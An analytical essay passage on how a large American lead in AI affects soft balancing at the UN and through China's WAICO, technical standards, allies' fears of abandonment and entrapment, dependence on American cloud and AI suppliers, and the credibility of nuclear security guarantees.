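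The United States objected anyway. Its delegation asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members on February 12, 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because one of the members was Russian. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China (AP, 2026). The American delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

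The vote fails the test, even though it looks like a coalition of almost everyone against the AI leader. Governments gave up nothing to support the panel, which does not deprive the United States of anything it needs. Many countries also had an obvious domestic reason to vote for it, because they have few AI experts and want an independent account of what the technology can do.

Support shrank when American dominance became the issue. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution backing the panel and the dialogue. Russia's deputy UN ambassador said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, according to Aleshin's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026).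 The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, and this time the EU joined the United States in objecting, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Distrust of Russia probably accounts for some of the opposition, but the EU, which had welcomed the panel in February, would not support it on these terms.

The EU prefers rules that the United States accepts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, European officials hoped that a weaker Trump would make a global agreement more likely. Brooks and Wohlforth would call this bargaining, because the plan depends on American consent. That dependence also suggests that American voters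 may do more to restrain American AI than foreign governments can.

Concern for public safety and countries' desire for a say in how AI is governed explain the UN bodies better than soft balancing does. Russia's resolution is an exception, but it was only rhetorical balancing. There is no sign that either body has changed what the American government or American companies do.

### China's AI organization

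China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. By mid-August, 38 countries had signed, but none of the founders belongs to the EU or the G7.

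In "Интеллектуальное большинство", published in *Kommersant*, the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik explains that each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The organization deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Twenty-six of the 38 founders could outvote China, but China hosts the headquarters, and the agreement doesn't limit how much of the funding can come from one donor.

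China's purpose comes closest of these cases to soft balancing. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi Jinping warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets as a rebuke of American policy. He also criticized restrictions on advanced chip exports, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. An organization that got dozens of countries to adopt Chinese models and technical rules would reduce America's market share and make its chip controls less effective.

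Most of WAICO's other founders have simpler reasons to join. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, and membership requires little in return. Kazakhstan hedged by joining the American-led Pax Silica group in June 2026 and WAICO a month later. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was still considering its invitation to WAICO in August.

WAICO has not yet hurt the United States much, since countries could already download Chinese models and China has few advanced chips to spare. Its main effect on American behavior may be that the State Department drafted a letter to tell Pax Silica members to avoid rival initiatives. Such pressure would be the opposite of restraint, though it could still hurt the United States if countries like Kazakhstan resented having to choose.

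So WAICO is partly an attempt by China at soft balancing and partly industrial policy, since Chinese companies want customers abroad. For most other participants, it is a source of training and contacts.

### Technical standards

Standards could restrain American companies more quietly than laws do, because a company that wants to sell worldwide has a reason to build one product that meets everyone's requirements. The main international committee on AI standards belongs jointly to ISO and IEC, where national delegations vote, and the American standards institute runs the committee's secretariat. European standards bodies are writing the detailed rules for high-risk systems under the AI Act, and American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries. Companies also write standards among themselves.

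The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic have obtained certificates for some of their services. But the standard covers how an organization manages AI, including who is responsible for assessing risks, so a company can meet it without changing a model. There is no known case of a frontier developer retraining or withdrawing a model because of it.

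Most of the standards that have visibly changed American products came from American companies, and they spread American technology more than they restrain it. In February 2024, OpenAI began adding information about origin to DALL-E 3 images, using a standard that Adobe and Microsoft had helped create. Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to other software in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year.

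A country with a large market can try to impose its own standard. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese security standard, which foreign manufacturers could get only by working with selected Chinese companies. The United States protested, Intel said it would stop selling the affected chips in China, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. The attempt was industrial policy, and it failed because China still needed the chips. China has much more bargaining power today, but its mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, has little effect on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because they do not offer their chatbots in China.

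Europe's standards serve the more ordinary purpose of helping companies obey a safety law, and they have come too late to change any American product. The European Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. AI changes so fast that even standards finished on schedule may cover models that developers have already replaced.

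## Allies' fears of abandonment and entrapment

Most governments that would like to restrain American AI power also rely on American protection. They have to worry both that Washington won't help if someone attacks them and that it will pull them into a war they don't want.

### Snyder's dilemma

The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, showed how the fears of abandonment and entrapment conflict. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the support it promised. Entrapment is being drawn into a conflict over an ally's interests that the state does not share. A state that fears abandonment can promise its ally more support, host more of its troops and back it in every quarrel. But the ally may then take more risks because it is sure of support. If the state keeps its distance instead, the ally may decide the state isn't worth defending.

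Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state that stays close to its ally faces a 5% chance of abandonment and a 15% chance of entrapment. If it keeps its distance, the chances are 15% and 3%. Staying close lowers the first risk by 10 points and raises the second by 12, so it is the better choice if abandonment would be more than 1.2 times as harmful as entrapment. Estonia stays close because it could lose its independence if its allies abandoned it, whereas the United States would survive the loss of Estonia and so can worry more about entrapment.

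Snyder distinguished direct from indirect dependence on an ally. A state depends directly if it needs the ally's military help, and indirectly if it would suffer from a rival's conquest of that ally. During the Cold War, Western Europe depended on the United States directly. The United States depended on Western Europe mostly indirectly, because it wanted to contain the Soviet Union. A patron (the stronger ally) can therefore have good reason to defend a country whose army it hardly needs.

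A weaker ally can strongly fear both abandonment and entrapment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, argue that it has few ways to prevent either. In the late 1950s, Japan hosted American bases and feared that they would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. The security treaty of the time gave Japan no way to influence what the Americans did.

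### What an AI lead changes

A large American lead in AI would make allies more directly dependent on the United States. An army that uses American models to find targets, translate intercepted messages and plan its supplies needs American help every day, not only after an attack. Abandonment would therefore do more harm to the ally, which gives it more reason to stay close even if it dislikes American policy.

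AI also leaves allies with fewer alternatives. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, compare alliances to investments and find that states tend to spread the risk of unreliable partners by putting them in alliances with several members or by signing more alliances. Spreading risk works less well if the same shock can make several partners fail. Britain, Germany and Japan could promise to defend one another, but if their armed forces all ran on American AI, a single decision in Washington could weaken all three. Open-weight models would limit the damage, though they probably wouldn't restore full performance.

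A lead in AI could also make the allies' interests diverge. If American AI protected American cities better than it protected Seoul, Washington could accept a risk of war that South Korea could not. The United States and China might also fight over something that hardly concerns the allies, such as the sabotage of a data center in Texas. NATO agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of mutual defense, so Washington could ask European governments for help. A common fear of Chinese AI might instead bring allies closer, but this is more likely in Japan than in Portugal.

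The effect on the American need for bases and troops is harder to predict. Long-range drones and automated analysis of satellite images might let the United States watch China with fewer people in Japan. But cheap short-range drones have to take off near their targets, and they need crews, supplies and repair shops nearby. The United States also increasingly depends, indirectly, on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, because it cannot risk letting China control their chip industries.

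Poland has no comparable asset. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *How America's allies can preserve the West*, officials in Warsaw were shocked in May 2026 when Washington canceled a planned deployment of 4,000 troops. The decision had no apparent connection to AI, but countries that mainly offer a place to station soldiers would lose bargaining power if AI let the United States do without those soldiers.

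### How often allies keep their promises

Scholars have tried to measure the risk of abandonment by counting wars in which a treaty required an ally to act. Early studies found that allies joined their partners in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this figure misleading because many treaties promise only neutrality or consultation. They compared what each state did with what it had promised and found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

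Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003, and the rate fell to 50%. The newest estimate, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is about two-thirds. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defense research institute, explains much of the disagreement and adds rates for defense pacts alone:

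| | Period | Promises counted | Share honored |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leeds and colleagues** | 1816–1944 | Defense, offense and nonaggression | 74.5% |
| **Berkemeier and Fuhrmann** | 1816–2003 | Several types | 50% |
| **Berkemeier and Fuhrmann** | 1816–2003 | Defense only | 41% |
| **Berkemeier and Fuhrmann** | 1945–2003 | Defense only | 14% |
| **Chiba and colleagues** | About 200 years | Alliances invoked by war | About 67% |

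The period makes the biggest difference to whether allies keep their promises. Storm counts 59 tests of alliances before 1945 and 43 afterward. These counts and the rates in the table imply that allies honored defense pacts in 36 of the earlier cases (61%) but only six of the later ones. The type of promise matters too, since a state can keep a nonaggression pact by doing nothing.

The later figure probably makes allies look less reliable than they were. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having helped only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. By this standard, the United States broke every defense promise triggered between 1945 and 2003. One supposed failure was in 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The United States sent its navy to escort supply ships to the islands and gave Taiwan advanced missiles, but did not enter the fighting.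 Two more came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, because the United States had promised to defend both.

Wars also test an unusual group of alliances, because enemies have more reason to attack a state whose allies look unreliable. Storm calculates that only 19% of the defense alliances active after 1945 were tested, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO does not count as tested, even though it invoked its mutual defense promise after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the data cover only wars between states. Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, mainly those with several members, but they attribute this to a small number of closely related cases.

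None of these rates is a good estimate of the chance that the United States would defend Japan. The reasons states break commitments are more useful. Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states were more likely to break a commitment if their power or policymaking process had changed since they made it. This gives the allies of an AI leader reason to worry. The United States signed its main treaties in the 1940s and 1950s, and AI could change its power relative to its allies within a few years.

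Enemies may also react to such changes. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* treats recent shifts in military capability as changes in how reliable an alliance looks to a challenger. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that occurred were less likely to escalate, perhaps because a state that doubts its allies is more willing to back down. A sudden shift in AI capability might therefore lead to more challenges to American allies but not to more wars.

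### How often alliances drag states into war

Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entanglement from entrapment. A state is entangled when its alliance draws it into a war it would otherwise have stayed out of. Entrapment is entanglement caused by an ally's aggressive behavior. Kim thinks entrapment is rare, partly because powerful states can put conditions in their treaties and refuse to fight for a reckless ally.

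Michael Beckley's 2015 study, summarized in his War on the Rocks article *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, covered 188 military disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010. He found possible entanglement in 18 of them. These belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, Vietnam, Bosnia and Kosovo. He argues that even in these conflicts, the United States had other important reasons to act. He also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating.

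Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, objects that Beckley closely examined the 18 suspicious disputes but not the other 170. His list leaves out the Korean War, although American officials wanted to fight there in 1950 partly to keep the trust of Japan and the European allies. She adds that even a short list is not reassuring if it includes Vietnam. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, reviewed the research for RAND and concluded that entanglement contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. But they knew of no case in which an ally emboldened by American promises had entrapped the United States in a war.

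These studies are more reassuring for Washington than for its allies, because they examine whether weak states drag strong ones into wars. Strong states also draw weaker allies into their wars. Denmark sent troops to Iraq and Afghanistan largely to show that it was a good ally, and 43 Danish soldiers died in Afghanistan.

Allies also have reason to fear wars that their patron fights without them. Research discussed in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 112* finds that allies often oppose such wars because they expect the patron to exhaust itself and neglect them. AI could make this problem worse. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably lose its main source of new chips just when its forces needed more computing power. It might then take computing capacity away from allies without intending to abandon them.

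A patron can be drawn into a partner's war without a treaty, and then it has no treaty conditions to protect it. In 1853 Britain had no obligation to defend the Ottoman Empire against Russia. The Ottomans fought anyway, and Britain joined them the next year because it could not accept a Russian victory. Taiwan has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980, but its chip factories give Washington a strong interest in its survival. Taiwan is therefore one of the few partners that might be able to entrap the United States, though it has little reason to try, since it would suffer first and most from a war.

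### The strikes on data centers in the Gulf

During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The data centers also served customers from countries that took no part in the war.

Iran might have wanted to disrupt computing for the American military, hurt a major American company, or frighten Gulf governments into pressing Washington to stop. The choice of targets fits all three motives.

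The strikes show that American-owned data centers can become targets, but not that hosting them brought the war to the Gulf. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, and American aircraft use Al Dhafra air base in the UAE, so Iran had reasons to attack both countries anyway. An attack on a country such as Malaysia, which has American-owned data centers but no American bases, would be clearer evidence that hosting them draws attacks.

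Hosting American data centers creates the same dilemma as hosting American bases. A company with billions of dollars at stake will want Washington to defend the country, which makes abandonment less likely. But the data centers also give an enemy of the United States a reason to strike there. This risk comes with the compute-for-access bargain that Leicht recommends to middle powers. A host could reduce it by asking for air defenses as part of the deal, or by keeping copies of its essential data and software abroad. Copies abroad would protect its hospitals and banks better than its bargaining position, because an enemy could still strike the data center.

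### Armies that run on American AI

Several allied armed forces already depend on American suppliers. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine battlefield information and help commanders plan. Australia announced in 2024 that Amazon would build a cloud for its top-secret data. In 2025 Germany's armed forces chose a version of Google's cloud that runs without an internet connection. Google could not simply switch it off remotely, but Germany would still need Google for updates.

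Contracts offer limited protection. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets the company end service with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it has to comply with the law or a government request. Defense ministries negotiate their own terms, which they rarely publish. When the American government sells arms directly, its standard terms let it cancel or suspend undelivered goods and services if the national interest requires it. Such a clause matters more for a cloud service, which the supplier has to provide continuously, than for a tank, which the buyer keeps after delivery.

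Israel bargained for better terms in its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Its finance ministry said the companies could not shut down services or refuse them to particular government bodies. Its arrangement with Microsoft was weaker. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. But even the Google and Amazon contract binds only the companies, so an American export order like the one of June 2026 would override it.

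The United States has withdrawn support from Ukraine, a partner but not a treaty ally, in the middle of a war. In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing intelligence for about a week, and the American company Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images bought by the US government. Unlike the June order, this cutoff won Washington a concession. Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, after which Washington resumed its support.

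A company can also refuse to help because it fears entrapment. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea. Gupta recounts that Musk had decided not to activate the service there. Musk later said that agreeing to Ukraine's request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

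Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", where a supplier could slow a model down, make it slightly less accurate or replace it with an older version, and deny having done so. The ally might not notice until a battle, and even then it could not easily tell sabotage from a fault. Testing the model regularly on a fixed set of military tasks would help, especially if the ally kept the tasks secret.

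None of this would necessarily count as abandonment in Snyder's sense, because no major American defense treaty promises access to the best AI models. An ally could therefore lose much of its fighting ability while its patron kept every written promise. Governments that want protection against this would have to add AI terms to their defense agreements, including minimum performance, notice before access is withdrawn, and the right to run a copy of the model on their own computers.

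### Deciding together when time is short

Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI will make it harder for allies to fight and decide together. Allies adopt AI at different speeds, store data in different formats and hesitate to share secrets, so their systems may not work with one another. AI can also shorten the time available for a decision, which makes it harder for NATO to get all its members to agree. An enemy could use fabricated videos or false orders to make allies distrust each other.

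The loss of time would hurt weaker allies most because they rely on diplomacy to avoid entrapment. Peh and colleagues describe three ways in which a weaker ally can restrain its patron during a crisis:

- It consults the patron privately and makes clear what it will not support.
- It seeks help from other countries or the United Nations.
- It talks to the adversary directly and offers inducements to negotiate.

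In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed the United States to make Taiwan's government withdraw from the disputed islands. South Korea also tried to restrain Washington during nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, most recently in 2017 and 2018. These efforts took weeks or months. They would be too slow to stop an American cyberattack that AI systems planned and launched from South Korean territory within an hour.

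Allies could ask to be consulted before some uses of American AI systems on their soil. Japan addressed part of its fear of entrapment this way in 1960, when the United States agreed to consult it before using bases in Japan for combat operations elsewhere. A similar agreement for AI might list the kinds of operation that the United States could carry out with systems on an ally's soil without consulting it first. Consultation would slow some American operations, but the ally would have less reason to keep the systems out.

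Doubts about a patron can also weaken an alliance in peacetime. In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo surveyed South Koreans and found that unreliable partners lowered their trust and their desire for military integration. The survey was not about AI, but allies need close integration to get the most from AI, since they have to share data and connect their networks. If American cutoffs make allies reluctant to do so, the United States could have the best models and still lack the radar, satellite and intelligence data that its allies collect closest to China and Russia.

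## Security guarantees from a patron with a large AI lead

In 1961 French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. De Gaulle doubted it, and France had already tested its own atomic bomb. Most other American allies relied on extended deterrence, a promise to use force, including nuclear force, to protect an ally from attack. Such a promise is easy to believe as long as the attacker can't reach the patron's own cities. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, keeping the promise might have meant losing those cities.

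A large lead in AI could make the American promise to defend allies more believable by protecting American cities from retaliation. But it could also make those allies less useful to Washington, and so less worth the risk.

### When the promise is believable

In the simplest version of the problem, a patron defends its ally if V > p × L. V is what the ally is worth to the patron, p is the chance that defending it brings nuclear retaliation on the patron, and L is what that retaliation would cost. Here are three cases with invented numbers:

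| | V | p | L | p × L | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI lead** | 10 | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | No |
| **AI makes retaliation less likely** | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| **AI also makes the ally less useful** | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | No |

A patron that values its ally at 10% of what it would lose from retaliation will accept up to a 10% risk of retaliation to defend it. If that value falls to 4%, the patron will accept only a 4% risk. Taiwan and South Korea would probably remain valuable to a patron because of their chips, but Poland might not.

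The condition leaves out the ordinary costs of war and assumes that the ally is lost if the patron stays out. It also treats V as fixed, although a patron that abandons one ally may lose the trust of others.

### Can AI find and stop nuclear weapons?

To lower p substantially, the patron must threaten its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy of Carnegie and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The patron could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever missiles survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will soon make any of these reliable.

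Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead might be able to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent in the mid-2030s. He thinks the obstacle has been cost more than physics. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, a country could afford far more satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is almost useless underwater, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one has failed. Pimpale suggests using satellite radar to detect submarines' wakes, satellite lasers to detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather, and drones to follow them. Winter-Levy thinks watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of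 which can't stay out for long. A rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

AI is better suited to finding the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. American intelligence agencies probably already collect more data than their analysts can study, and models could greatly narrow the search. But Lalwani points out that a rival could hang netting over roads or build dummy trucks, which even a country far behind in AI can do.

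Missile defense depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can always afford to build more missiles. He says this would change if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold drop, and he predicts that AI will make military hardware only about ten times cheaper. A tenfold drop would make an interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the rival could still add much cheaper decoys.

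Even a tenfold saving looks optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 49% to 69% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting the direct costs of building and launching rockets by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some savings there too, because much of the price of specialized parts covers design and testing.

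The two sides disagree less about command networks. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack a rival's warning system outright but might find flaws that delay or confuse it. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, though an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking war. Some states have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect more states to adopt systems like Perimeter if they fear losing their arsenals, which would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

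AI could also help the side hiding its weapons, as Geist expects. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes fake images inserted into satellite feeds and underwater drones that imitate submarines. According to the article, any lead in the search for weapons is likely to be short-lived and hard to measure.

Winter-Levy accepts that a sudden gain could leave a rival exposed until it adapted. He worries most about better analysis of intelligence that the United States already collects, because a rival might not notice the improvement. Large fleets of satellites and interceptors would be visible and take years to build. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer study by Pimpale, estimates that a country would need two to five years to achieve this after gaining a sufficient AI lead. Pimpale thinks the leading country could defeat its rival's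 countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones. That is plausible for software, but less so for dummy trucks and netting, which a rival can set up in weeks.

Pimpale's argument is also weaker in a crisis, which is the situation that matters most to allies. He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because most submarines are then in port and mobile missiles are at their bases. By the time a patron had to defend an ally, its rival would probably have sent its submarines and missiles out to hide.

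AI might therefore reduce L much more than p. Suppose a rival has 200 hidden missiles and there is a 30% chance that it would decide to retaliate. American strikes and defenses stop each missile with 99% reliability, independently of the others. There is still an 87% chance that at least one gets through, so p falls only from 30% to 26%. But on average only two get through. If V is 10, the promise becomes believable if the United States would lose less than about 38 from those few missiles, compared with 100 from the full attack.

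Whether a rival's few surviving weapons would deter the patron is a political judgment. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a few would be devastating enough to deter an attack, but American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An ally has to hope that the president shares the policymakers' view, and that the rival knows it.

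### Has nuclear superiority helped before?

Political scientists disagree about whether having more nuclear weapons than an opponent helps in a crisis. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with more weapons won more often. He argues that this side expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later book, calculates that states with more weapons were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

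Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, object that the 52 observations come from only 20 crises, because Kroenig counted each pairing twice, once for each side. They also say that he ignored alliances. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, he compared the Soviet arsenal with the British and French arsenals separately, which produced four observations in which the superior side won. But Britain and France were also protected by the United States, which had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allow for alliances, the advantage disappears. Their objection is especially damaging for security guarantees, because an ally wants to know whether its patron's weapons help it.

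*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to make another state give something up. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* reports that such threats worked for nuclear states 20% of the time and for other states 32% of the time. Against opponents without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time. Kroenig (2013) calls these findings bizarre because they suggest that weakness is an advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that scholars should judge data by how it was collected, whether or not they like the results.

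Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed Kroenig's data in *Survivability, Not Superiority* and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having more of them. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. If they are right, AI would help a patron in a crisis mainly by making its rival's weapons less likely to survive, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider very difficult.

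Governments also choose which crises to enter, and this can hide the effect of superiority. A state that knows it is much weaker may give way early, so the crises that remain tend to be between well-matched opponents. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps neglect this. In a 2024 draft, they expected a large nuclear advantage to help when a threat surprises its target, because the target had no chance to consider the advantage and back out. A secret gain in AI could create such a surprise, but the leader would have to reveal it to benefit.

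Most of this research is about forcing an opponent to give something up, but an ally wants its patron to prevent an attack. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, studied 54 cases of this kind of deterrence between 1900 and 1980. Deterrence worked better when the defender had close ties with the threatened state and a favorable balance of forces nearby. They found no systematic link between success and either the overall strategic balance or having nuclear weapons. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, studied 58 cases and found that deterrence worked better when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory.

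Other research gives nuclear weapons a larger role. *The Extended Deterrent Value of Nuclear Weapons* (Huth, 1990) found that they helped deter opponents that had none. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) used a formal model based on Huth's reasoning and found that nuclear weapons, alliances and the balance of forces all influenced decisions.

The closest test of an AI leader's promise is Suh's *Nuclear balance and extended deterrence*, which found no evidence that the allies of the Cold War superpowers were safer when their patron had a larger nuclear advantage over the other superpower. But the data include few or no cases like the near-total advantage that Pimpale imagines, because both superpowers could retaliate for most of the Cold War. Suh's result is a good reason to doubt that a modest improvement in finding submarines would protect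 Japan, but we can infer much less from it about a patron that could find all of them.

Huth's results suggest a more promising use of AI. If American and allied forces used it to stop an invasion in its first days, the attacker could not expect a quick victory, and Washington might not need to threaten nuclear war. This would not require finding submarines. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that the side with better AI could win wars over third countries even if both sides kept their nuclear weapons. They warn that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still protect its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

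### Reasons to strike early

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act while it still has one. Pimpale thinks this danger would begin well before anyone finished building the satellites and interceptors, because states would act on what they expected. They might build more weapons, give themselves less time to check a warning before launching, or attack the leader's chip supply and data centers. The threat of mutual AI sabotage rests on the same incentive.

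How far a rival would go to protect its deterrent depends on what it risks by acting. Suppose losing the deterrent would do the rival 100 units of harm, and acting now would prevent the loss. If a nuclear war would do it 90 units of harm, the rival should start one only if it is more than 90% sure that it would otherwise lose the deterrent. If sabotaging a data center would bring retaliation that does 10 units of harm, the rival should do it if it is more than 10% sure. Sabotage is therefore more likely than a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess how bad it would be to live with a rival that had won the AI race.

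Allies could suffer most during this transition. A rival might blockade or attack Taiwan to stop the supply of chips to American data centers. It might do so while p is still high and the American promise is still hard to believe, before AI makes that promise more believable.

Uncertainty could also hold a rival back. The Modern War Institute's analysis notes that a state that can't trust its information about the nuclear balance may arm faster and spy more aggressively, but it has less reason to attack first because it can't be confident of success. The defensive measures are also risky. Winter-Levy points out that missile trucks have more accidents if they drive faster, and that officers with the authority to launch on their own could start a war by mistake.

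### What allies believe

Deterring an enemy and reassuring an ally are separate problems. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary in the 1960s, thought a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that Europeans needed to be 95% sure of it. Enemies and allies both have to worry about the worst case, but an ally's worst case is that its patron doesn't help.

AI could widen this gap. If American analysts secretly learned how to track every Chinese submarine, the United States might become more willing to defend South Korea. But South Korea would not know, and telling it would risk revealing the secret to China. During the Cold War, the United States reassured allies more visibly by stationing nuclear weapons on or near their territory. It withdrew most of those in Europe after the Soviet collapse, and NDU Press (2024) called for renewed attention to whether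 allies still find the American promise to defend them credible.

Many people in allied countries want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, which suggests that doubts about the patron's promise to defend them are common. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, found that 76% of South Koreans did, the highest share since it began asking in 2010. In a March 2025 poll, about 53% of Poles were in favor and 28% were opposed. Support was lower in Germany, where a 2025 survey by the polling company Forsa found 31% in favor and 64% against.

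These figures measure trust only indirectly. South Koreans may want nuclear weapons for prestige, or as insurance against the United States failing to defend them, even if they consider that unlikely. Korean surveys have also found that support drops when the question mentions consequences such as economic sanctions.

Governments have been more cautious than voters. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has ruled out nuclear weapons but won American support in late 2025 for nuclear-powered submarines. That December, an official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government said its policy against them had not changed. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, went further in February 2026 and called for his country to work toward a nuclear capability.

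European governments are mostly looking to France and Britain. In July 2025 the two countries agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces and said that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would build more warheads and could temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft in allied countries, though only the French president could order their use. France cannot hope to destroy Russia's arsenal, so p would stay high and the French promise depends on V. Germans may find it believable because France, unlike the United States, could hardly be safe if Russia defeated Germany.

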